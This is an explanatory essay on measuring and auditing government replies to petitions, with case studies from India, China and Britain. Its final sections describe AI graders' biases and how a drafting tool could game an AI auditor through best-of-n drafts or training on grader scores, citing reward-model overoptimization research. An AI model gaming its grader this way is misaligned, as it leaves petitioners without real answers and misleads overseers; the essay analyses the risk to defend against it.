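Some outcomes take much longer to check than others. A computer may match a list of pensioners to bank payments in a few minutes, but inspecting 1,000 potholes takes a person weeks. A ministry could therefore verify every payment but only a sample of repairs.

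### Phoning farmers in Telangana

A large experiment in the Indian state of Telangana shows that officials may work better just because they know someone will ask the public about the result. In May 2018 the state began giving 5.7 million farmers cheques worth about $900 million in total, for seed and fertiliser before the monsoon. Local agricultural officers organised the distribution. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues randomly selected 122 of the 498 officers for monitoring (*Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, 2021). The state's agriculture commissioner told those officers by video that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers and report the results to the officers and their superiors.

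The call centre asked whether and when farmers had received and cashed their cheques, whether anyone had demanded a bribe, and whether they were satisfied. It completed calls with 47.8% of the farmers in its sample. The researchers judged the experiment using bank records that covered nearly every farmer in the state, rather than these answers.

| Result in the bank records | Officers without monitoring | Effect of monitoring |
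|---|---|---|
| Farmer cashed the cheque before the monsoon | 69% | +2.4 percentage points |
| Farmer ever cashed the cheque | 83% | +1.3 percentage points |

About 17,800 more farmers got their money, and the number who never got it fell by 7.8%. Calling the monitored officers' farmers cost about $36,000, which is between three and four dollars per completed call, or 3.6 cents for each extra dollar that reached a farmer.

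By the time the reports reached officers in July, farmers had already cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash. Officers could not have used the information, so expecting to be checked must have changed their behaviour. Farmers without listed phone numbers, whom the call centre could not ring, benefited about as much as those with them. Officers also issued no fewer soil test cards, which was another measured job. This is some evidence that they did not neglect unmeasured work, though the government had told them to put the cheques first.

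Satisfaction was 93% among the farmers who answered, and monitoring had no detectable effect on it. The survey was too small to rule out a modest effect on a score that high, but the bank records showed an improvement that did not appear in the satisfaction answers.

The factual answers agreed with the bank records in 88.6% of cases. They were less reliable for comparing officers. In 31% of pairs of officers from the same district, the calls and the bank records disagreed about which officer had done better, mostly because there were too few calls. Muralidharan and colleagues concluded that a superior could use such data to decide whom to push harder or praise, but not whom to suspend or promote.

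The officers in the experiment were distributing cheques to farmers, who knew whether they had received them, but petitioners often cannot tell whether a refusal is legally correct. The experiment also covered only one round of payments, so it cannot show whether officers would have learned to influence the calls. Still, the method would work easily for petitions that ask for money or a repair. A ministry could phone a random sample of petitioners instead of waiting for the unhappy ones to write again.

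### Targets that approach 100%

In June 2025 the general office of China's cabinet warned local governments not to set unrealistic targets for their hotlines or focus too narrowly on rankings, and encouraged them to assess offices in separate bands and categories (国务院办公厅, 2025). The stated aims are to handle requests better and reduce the burden on local staff. The official English summary, *China to further standardize, enhance 12345 hotline services* (2025), leaves out the warning.

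The guidance still calls for local governments to enforce time limits, phone people back and pass badly handled cases to a higher level. It gives no figure for an unrealistic target, so city officials who want 98% satisfaction can treat that target as realistic.

Ma Liang, a professor at Peking University who studies the hotlines, explained the difficulty in an interview with 中国城市报 (2026). Without assessment from above, local offices give the hotline little attention, but with it they watch the indicators more closely than the people who call. He proposed several changes:

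- weight the results by caseload, since busy offices do worse on the usual rates
- give difficult cases their own indicators
- reward offices that prevent complaints
- use rankings cautiously, and avoid punishing whoever comes last
- replace follow-up calls with data that the system already records.

Separate indicators for difficult cases would do the most to reduce empty replies. An office that solves a land dispute in two months should not be compared with one that replaces street lamps. Rewarding prevention is riskier because, like China's old petition rankings, it could also benefit offices that discourage people from complaining.

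Payment records would be a better measure than a phone survey. But if the existing data show only when an official accepted, answered and closed a case, using them instead of calls would remove the petitioner's account and leave nothing to check the official's against.

### Why a weighted average rewards empty replies

Governments usually combine several metrics into one weighted score. Yueyang's published hotline scores match a formula that gives 30% to closure, 30% to punctuality, 20% to avoiding rework and 20% to avoiding dissatisfied petitioners. An office can therefore close every case on time with no rework, leave every petitioner dissatisfied and still score 80. A city development company with one case and one dissatisfied petitioner received that score, and an office that did nothing about its only case scored 40.

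Of the 69 offices with hotline cases that month, 66 earned an A, including the China Unicom branch, where 21% of petitioners were dissatisfied. The centre deducted a point from an office's wider assessment for each false or off-topic closure it identified. But offices gained half a point for each favourable case story they placed in a city-level or larger news outlet, so three stories more than offset one false closure.

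A stricter rule gives a reply one point if it is both on time and substantive, and zero if it is late or empty. In an invented example, two offices have 100 petitions each, and a weighted score counts punctuality for 60% and substance for 40%.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| On time and substantive | 20 | 30 |
| On time but empty | 80 | 0 |
| Late but substantive | 0 | 70 |
| Weighted score | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 100 = 58 |
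| All-or-nothing score | 20 | 30 |

Office A scores higher under the weighted average because its 80 empty letters add 48 points. Under the all-or-nothing rule, those letters add nothing, and Office B scores higher. Most petitioners would surely prefer Office B, where everyone eventually gets an answer.

Drafting tools make the weighted average much easier to satisfy with empty replies. In the earlier example of an office with 100 staff hours, a substantive reply took 3 hours without a tool and an empty one took half an hour. If punctuality has weight a, an empty reply earns a points and a substantive one earns 1. An hour of empty replies earns more points than an hour of substantive ones whenever a/0.5 is more than 1/3, so the weight on punctuality has to stay below about 17%. With the tool, an empty reply takes 0.05 hours and a substantive one 2.55, so the weight has to stay below 2% and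 punctuality barely counts.

An office with a fixed number of working hours would soon have sent an empty letter to every petitioner. It might then spend the remaining time investigating, unless managers cut its staff because it can earn 60 points in 5 hours.

The all-or-nothing rule still gives officers no reason to answer a petition that is already late. Office B's 70 late answers count for no more than Office A's empty ones. A ministry could reduce this problem by also publishing how many cases are overdue and how old they are, or by giving half a point for a late substantive reply and nothing for an empty one. Under the half-point rule, Office A would score 20 and Office B 65.

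The rule also requires someone to judge whether each reply is substantive. Reading every reply would be expensive, so in practice the score would have to come from a sample.

### One clock for the reply and another for the remedy

With a single deadline, an officer who cannot finish the investigation in time must either reply to the pensioner late or close the case too soon. Separate deadlines for the first reply and the finished investigation would let him reply to her quickly without pretending he has finished.

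The first deadline might give the office five working days to tell the petitioner who has the case, what that person is checking and when to expect a decision. This letter would not close the case, so it is reasonable to measure whether the office sends it on time. A drafting tool could safely write most of it, provided the office had actually assigned an officer and chosen a date.

The second clock, which times the remedy, would run until the bank recorded the petitioner's payment or the office sent a refusal with reasons she could check. India's separate time limit for appeals does not measure this, because it starts only if the petitioner complains again. Kazakhstan's short limit for carrying out a decision is closer.

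The length of the second clock should reflect how soon the person needs the remedy and how long it takes to provide. In Telangana, researchers counted payments as on time if they came before the monsoon, because farmers had to buy seed by then. Providing a water pipe takes longer than making a payment. In Jammu and Kashmir, villagers had asked officials for a water supply for about ten years before they filed an online complaint in September 2022. The government released 39 million rupees, and work began that November. Recording only the arrival of water would have shown no progress in those two months, so large projects also need dates for the funding and the start of work.

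If replies include dates, a ministry can measure the share of promises it keeps. This would reveal broken promises like the one made in Mr Rao's name. Officials might then promise dates far in the future, so the ministry should also publish how long people typically wait.

A deadline for remedies tempts offices to refuse claims, because refusal is the quickest way to meet it. A ministry should therefore track how many petitions each office refuses and how many of those refusals fail on appeal. If an office's refusal rate rises from 20% to 35% after the deadline takes effect and appeal officers overturn more of its refusals, the office is probably refusing people it ought to pay.

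## Which audits detect and deter empty replies

A rising refusal rate can be a sign that an office is turning away people it ought to pay, but somebody has to read the letters to find out which refusals were wrong. In a content audit, people from outside the office compare a sample of its replies with the petitions they answer. India's grievance department did something close to this when it sampled about 50 reports per type of complaint, but without a count of the empty ones, nobody can tell whether the next batch is better.

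### How to run a content audit

1. The auditors pick closed cases at random from the office's full register. The register must include transfers, forced closures and messages that software archived, since those are good places to hide an empty reply.
2. A clerk removes the officer's name and any sign of whether a drafting tool wrote the letter.
3. Two readers separately read each original petition and list what it asks, before they see the reply.
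4. They score the reply with the five tests, one request at a time. A third reader settles any disagreement.
5. The auditors check the facts and actions in the reply against case files and payment records, or telephone the petitioner.
6. They publish the number of replies they read, the share that were empty and how often the two readers agreed.

Readers who start with the reply may forget that the pensioner asked about March, because its 400 sympathetic words distract them. They also should not know whether AI drafted the reply, since someone who distrusts AI may give its letters lower scores. Once the scores are final, the clerk can restore the labels and the ministry can compare AI-drafted letters with the rest. But officers may use the tool mostly for easy cases, so a difference in scores would not prove that the tool caused it.

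Without the fifth step, the audit would miss false reasons and broken promises, such as the one about Mr Rao. Auditors can look up a payment in a few minutes, but other claims, such as those about a site inspection, take much longer to check. They might therefore check every payment and a random quarter of the other claims.

The published result should be easy to understand. Samson and colleagues interviewed 18 people who help the City of Amsterdam choose or use language models. Even the technical staff struggled to see what a raw benchmark score meant for their work, and they said such scores would tempt them to just pick the model with the highest score. "Of 200 replies, 40 settled nothing" is much harder to misread than "quality: 7.8". The office should also reopen those 40 cases, because the petitioners are still waiting for an answer.

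### What a sample of 200 can show

If the auditors read n replies and find that a share q are empty, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

If an audit samples 200 replies and finds 20% empty, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the true share is probably between 14.5% and 25.5%. The margin is about the same whether the office answers 5,000 letters or 200,000, because the total hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

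| Replies read | Margin if 20% are empty |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |
| 800 | 2.8 points |

India's samples of about 50 were therefore large enough to tell a common fault from a rare one, but too small to rank ministries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an office with 20% empty replies and one with 30%, auditors would need to read about 290 replies from each. For India's 40 larger ministries and departments, that would be nearly 12,000 replies, which would take one reader almost 3,000 hours at 15 minutes each. An annual ranking is feasible, but a monthly one would be expensive.

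The margin of error covers only chance in sampling, not readers' mistakes. If readers recognise 80% of empty replies and never mark a good one as empty, and they judge 20% of the sample to be empty, the true share is about 25%.

### When an audit deters

An officer who sends an empty reply saves the 2.5 hours that an investigation would have taken. Call the chance of an audit p, the chance that the audit exposes the reply d, and the penalty F, measured in the hours of work the officer would do to avoid it. An officer who weighs only these costs will investigate if

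p × d × F > 2.5

The penalty must therefore exceed 2.5/(p × d). India's portal resolved 199,968 grievances in June 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. The last row of the table applies the formula to an audit of 200 of them.

| Check | Chance of a check | Chance it exposes an empty reply | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors read 5% of replies | 5% | 80% | 62.5 hours |
| A call centre asks every petitioner, and 40% answer | 40% | 80% | 7.8 hours |
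| Auditors read 200 replies out of 199,968 | 0.1% | 80% | About 3,100 hours |

A national sample of 200 replies would measure the problem well, because precision depends mostly on the number of replies auditors read. It would deter almost nobody, because deterrence depends on the share they read, and with a share this small the penalty would have to be worth more than a year and a half of full-time work.

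A penalty of 62.5 hours, the time needed for 25 investigations, is harsh for one letter but not absurd. A supervisor who found an empty reply could require the officer to re-examine 25 other closed cases. Doing only the investigation he skipped would take him 2.5 hours, which deters him only if he is certain to be caught. An officer who regularly sends empty replies takes a much larger risk, because if each has a 4% chance of being exposed, auditors have a 98% chance of exposing at least one of 100.

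Asking petitioners looks far cheaper, but some will give the wrong answer. A man whose claim was correctly refused may say that nobody answered him. If 20% of people with substantive replies wrongly report them as empty, an officer who investigates also risks punishment. Investigating then lowers his risk only from 80% to 20%, so the penalty has to rise from 7.8 hours to 10.4. It would be fairer to use the calls to choose which cases auditors read, and to punish nobody on a petitioner's word alone. Officers may still work better under this system, as they did in Telangana once they knew that a call centre would phone the farmers.

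A drafting tool does not change the 2.5 hours that an empty reply saves, because it speeds up empty and substantive letters equally. But polished drafts could lead readers to miss more empty replies. If detection halved to 40%, the penalty needed to deter empty replies under a 5% audit would double to 125 hours.

Penalties don't give officers more time to investigate. In the hypothetical office with a drafting tool and 100 staff hours, officers could investigate only 38 of the 100 petitions by the deadline. If auditors punished them for the other 62, they might describe investigations that never happened. Officers need permission to send an honest interim reply and leave the case open, and the manager who sets the staffing should be held accountable for the delay.

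### Auditors who depend on the office they audit

An audit can be useless even when it is compulsory and carries severe penalties. In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit an audit of their emissions every year. The state could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

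*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking the required samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all. The reported readings clustered just below the legal limit, and 29% of audits falsely showed a plant's emissions as within it.

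The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
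- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Firms working under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which was reasonable because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

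Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat visits do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to find clients, and a plant can undo the effect of a higher fee by paying the auditor on the side. They also have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had its own effect.

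A ministry that hires a consultancy to audit its letters, and can choose a different one next year, is repeating Gujarat's old system. A central audit office should instead assign readers at random, pay them a fixed fee and have a second team recheck a fifth of the letters. Accuracy pay would be harder to copy, because two honest readers can disagree about whether a letter is thorough, whereas an emission has a true value that another laboratory can measure. Accuracy pay should therefore depend on facts, such as whether a reader noticed that a promised payment never arrived.

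### Hide the sample but publish the weights

If officers know that coverage makes up half of the audit score and reasons only a tenth, they may write letters that mention every point without explaining any. Some reformers would keep the weights secret. This old idea is often compared to an exam, where students revise the whole syllabus because they don't know the questions.

In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) worked out when secrecy helps. They extended Holmstrom and Milgrom's model by assuming that a worker knows which of two tasks is easier for him and his employer does not. If the employer publishes a pay formula that adds up points for each task, it cannot get every kind of worker to do some of both, even by offering a choice of contracts. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random between two formulas, each favouring a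 different task, and reveal the choice only after the work is done.

Suppose an audit scores coverage and reasons out of 100 each, and a coin toss decides which of them gets 80% of the weight. An officer who works only on coverage, scoring 100 on it and 0 on reasons, ends up with either 80 or 20. One who divides his effort and scores 50 on both gets 50 either way. Both approaches average 50, so an officer who dislikes risk will divide his effort.

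This protection also makes the officer bear more risk for the same amount of work. Ederer and colleagues found that secrecy is more likely to be worthwhile when workers dislike risk, when they have only a weak private preference between the tasks, and when the employer badly needs both tasks done. If the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, some published formula is always better than secrecy.

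Empty replies fall largely into that last category. Every ministry knows that writing a letter is easier than tracing a missing pension, and drafting tools have made it much easier still. The simpler remedy is to announce that a reply without a true, specific reason scores zero. Secret weights could still help with skills that vary among officers, such as reading old records and explaining the law.

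A secret formula can also be unfair. An officer who loses a promotion because of a formula he has never seen cannot check the result or know what to improve. A manager who picks the weights after seeing the scores can favour his friends. Drawing the weights by lot beforehand, depositing them with an outside body and publishing them afterwards would prevent this favouritism, but officers still wouldn't know the standard while they were working.

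Keeping the sample secret causes far fewer problems. In Gujarat everyone knew that 20% of readings would be repeated, but nobody knew which ones. Petition officers could likewise know all the tests, the weights and the chance of an audit without knowing which letters the auditors will read.

### Committees that can reject a reply

Some institutions read replies one by one and can send them back. The best known in Britain is the House of Commons Petitions Committee, which oversees public petitions on Parliament's website. The government must respond to any petition that gains 10,000 signatures, and has agreed to do so within 21 days.

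The committee considers whether each response "directly addresses the request of the petition", and can ask the government for a revised one. Staff described this standard on UK Parliament's page *Stop offering meaningless platitudes when responding to petitions*, where they rejected a petition of that name because it did not ask for a specific action. The standard is close to the coverage test, but applies to one central request.

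The committee used this power at its meeting on 14 May 2024, when it asked for new responses to three petitions, on service charges for homes, video games that publishers stop supporting, and protection for hedgehogs (Petitions Committee, 2024). It noted seven other responses without asking for changes, and accepted a revised one about smartphones for children under 16. Three out of ten is a substantial share, but one meeting is not enough to establish the usual rate.

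In a later case, more than 10,200 people asked the government to extend its promised ban on high-volume fracking to operations that use less liquid. DrillOrDrop's *Government response to fracking petition inadequate* (2025) reports that the committee asked for a new response because it felt the first did not deal directly with that request. A deadline metric would have counted the first response as a success if it arrived on time.

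The committee has little power over a minister who ignores it. Its chair, Cat Smith, told the Commons that a petition on clean air had waited more than 100 days for a response from the environment department, according to Parallel Parliament's *Point of Order* (2024). She had already written to the minister about the delay. In Parallel Parliament's record of the day's business (2024), the Deputy Speaker agreed that the committee was entitled to a timely response but said she had "no power to compel" the minister to answer its letter.

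The committee can embarrass the government in public. When a petition asked for insurance to cover cars instead of drivers, the transport department replied that it had no plans to change the system. The committee arranged a debate although the petition had only 60,448 signatures, short of the usual 100,000, and the member who introduced the debate called the reply "very trenchant". These debates take place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where members cannot vote on the request. In the Hansard Society's *Do petitions work?* (2025), Smith and the committee's first chair, Helen Jones, both favour giving members a vote. Another former chair, Catherine McKinnell, says petitions have had influence without a vote, since schools now teach water safety and suicide prevention after petitioners campaigned for them.

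It is hard to tell whether the committee has improved responses in general. Castel's *E-petitions to the UK Parliament from 2011 to 2019* compares the government's responses before and after the committee began work in 2015.

| | 2011–2015 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions over 10,000 signatures with a recorded response | 90.6% | 99.7% |
| Average length of the detailed response | 318 words | 402 words |

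In the earlier period, 89.5% of responses opened with a version of the same sentence. That sentence disappeared after 2015, and references to evidence and guidance became common. But Parliament launched a new website at the same time, and longer responses are not necessarily better. Castel still found departments pasting the same passages into replies to similar petitions, such as those asking for a new public holiday, though a shared answer can be proper when petitions ask for the same thing.

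The committee can read every response because there are so few. Only about 1% of the 116,846 petitions published in those eight years reached 10,000 signatures, or about three a week. A pensioner petitioning alone about a stopped payment would not have the response checked this way.

Scotland gives its petitions committee more control over closure. The Scottish Parliament explains that the committee can question the government, seek a debate or close the petition. A department therefore cannot end a case by sending an empty reply. The disadvantage is that the committee often takes much longer than the six to eight weeks in which it aims to return to a petition. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Annual Report of the Citizen Participation and Public Petitions Committee 2025-2026* (2026), the committee considered 164 petitions that year, 94 of which had first come before it in an earlier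 year.

Members of the Commons can also appeal when a minister gives an inadequate answer to a written question. The Procedure Committee, which hears these appeals, also promises in *Written Parliamentary questions* to check that departments are not sacrificing quality for speed. Members must exhaust other remedies first, so this process, like any appeal system, catches only the bad answers that someone is willing to pursue.

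### What ombudsmen add

Ombudsmen can inspect the file as well as the letter, so they can catch false reasons that a petitions committee would miss. They can also criticise a reply even if the decision behind it was right, as in the Belfast case about a neighbour's garden structure.

Few people who receive an empty letter complain to an ombudsman. If 2% of them did and the ombudsman upheld 80% of their complaints, a penalty would have to be worth 156 hours to deter empty letters. An ombudsman probably has more influence through codes and published decisions, which can lead an office to change its letters to thousands of people who never complained.

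Published rulings on AI-drafted replies are hard to find. Existing standards already cover most of what could go wrong, since a false or missing reason is a fault whether a person or an AI wrote the reply. The use of AI matters more when an ombudsman tries to find the cause of a fault. If the office keeps the draft, the documents the tool used and the reviewer's edits, the ombudsman can see whether the tool or the officer added a false detail, such as a made-up railway pension. Without those records, the office and the software supplier can blame each other.

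### Grading every reply with AI

India plans to check more than a sample of replies. According to the Press Information Bureau, the next version of its portal, still in development, will use AI to assess the quality of resolutions and identify cases that officials closed by transferring them or without effectively resolving them. The bureau gives no accuracy figures and does not say what will happen to an officer whose case the software flags.

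One of these two kinds of closure is much easier to detect than the other. Ordinary software can find cases that an officer forwarded and closed on the same day, because the register holds both dates. An AI grader, like a human auditor, needs the case file to judge whether an office solved a problem. Majithia and colleagues were able to use a model to grade answers about British public services because they had a correct answer to each question, taken from the government's website. They also warned that those answers would go out of date as policies changed. A petition has no such correct answer until somebody has investigated it.

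The best-known evidence on AI graders comes from general chatbot questions. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), asked GPT-4 and human experts which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81%. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Newer models may well be more consistent. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for petition replies.

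Graders also tend to favour length, which is a serious fault when the empty letter has 400 words and the substantive refusal has 34. Yann Dubois and colleagues measured this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), using a test in which a grading model compares a model's answers with a rival's. One model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to write at length. After a statistical adjustment for length, its win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Other researchers have found that models recognise and prefer their own writing, so a ministry should not use the same model to draft letters and grade them. Graders can also be deliberately misled, which is another reason for people to check their verdicts.

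A grader can have a high rate of agreement with human readers and still miss every empty reply. If 20% of replies are empty, a grader that passes every reply agrees with human readers 80% of the time. A ministry should instead measure the share of empty replies the grader catches and the share of substantive replies it wrongly flags. If those figures are 80% and 10%, and 20% of replies are again empty, the grader flags 240 of every 1,000 replies, and 80 of those are substantive.

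| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reply | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Substantive reply | 80 | 720 | 800 |

A third of the flagged letters are good ones. At India's volume, that would be about 16,000 false alarms a month, so an automatic penalty would be badly unjust. The flags are much more useful for choosing which letters auditors read. If auditors read a random tenth of the flagged letters and recognise 80% of the empty ones, an empty reply has a 6.4% chance of being caught. The penalty needed to deter empty replies falls to 39 hours, and auditors read 24 letters per 1,000, compared with 50 under a 5% random audit.

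Auditors must also read some of the letters that the grader passes. Otherwise they would never discover the 40 empty letters it missed, and officers might learn which kinds of empty letter it passes. A random sample of 200 replies, 40 of them empty, can provide a rough test of the grader. If it catches 32 of those 40, or 80%, its true catch rate could be 12 points higher or lower.

### Training the drafting tool on its own auditor

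Once a ministry has a grader, its developers may want to train the drafting tool to write drafts that score highly, just as they might train it on officials' ratings. The tool would probably improve at first, because the grader is right about most letters. But training rewards any draft that passes, including empty ones that the grader misses.

A tool can defeat an audit by writing several drafts and keeping the one the grader scores highest. Suppose the tool has no pension file, so every letter it can write is empty, and the grader misses one empty letter in five. If the tool writes ten drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, assuming that the grader's mistakes on the drafts are independent. Detection therefore falls from 80% with one draft to 11% with ten. Real drafts resemble one another, so the drop would probably be smaller in practice. Training the tool on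 the grader's scores can do more damage, because it makes every draft more likely to be a kind that the grader misses.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller graders to imitate it. When they optimised a language model's answers for the smaller graders' scores, those scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose for a while and then fell. A ministry in this position would see its audit results improve every month while its letters got worse.

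The same thing can happen without training. Developers who test 20 versions of a tool and keep the one with the best audit score are also selecting for the grader's mistakes. An officer who can see a letter's score before sending it and rewords the letter until it passes is doing the same.

An office can still use a grader to help with drafts, for example to point out that a letter has missed one of the pensioner's three questions. The audit then needs a different grader, preferably from another developer, and the drafting team should never receive its scores for individual letters. Human readers should retest the audit grader whenever the drafting tool changes. If the grader caught 80% of empty replies before an update and catches 50% afterwards, the ministry should distrust any improvement in the scores and rely on the human sample until it has a better grader.
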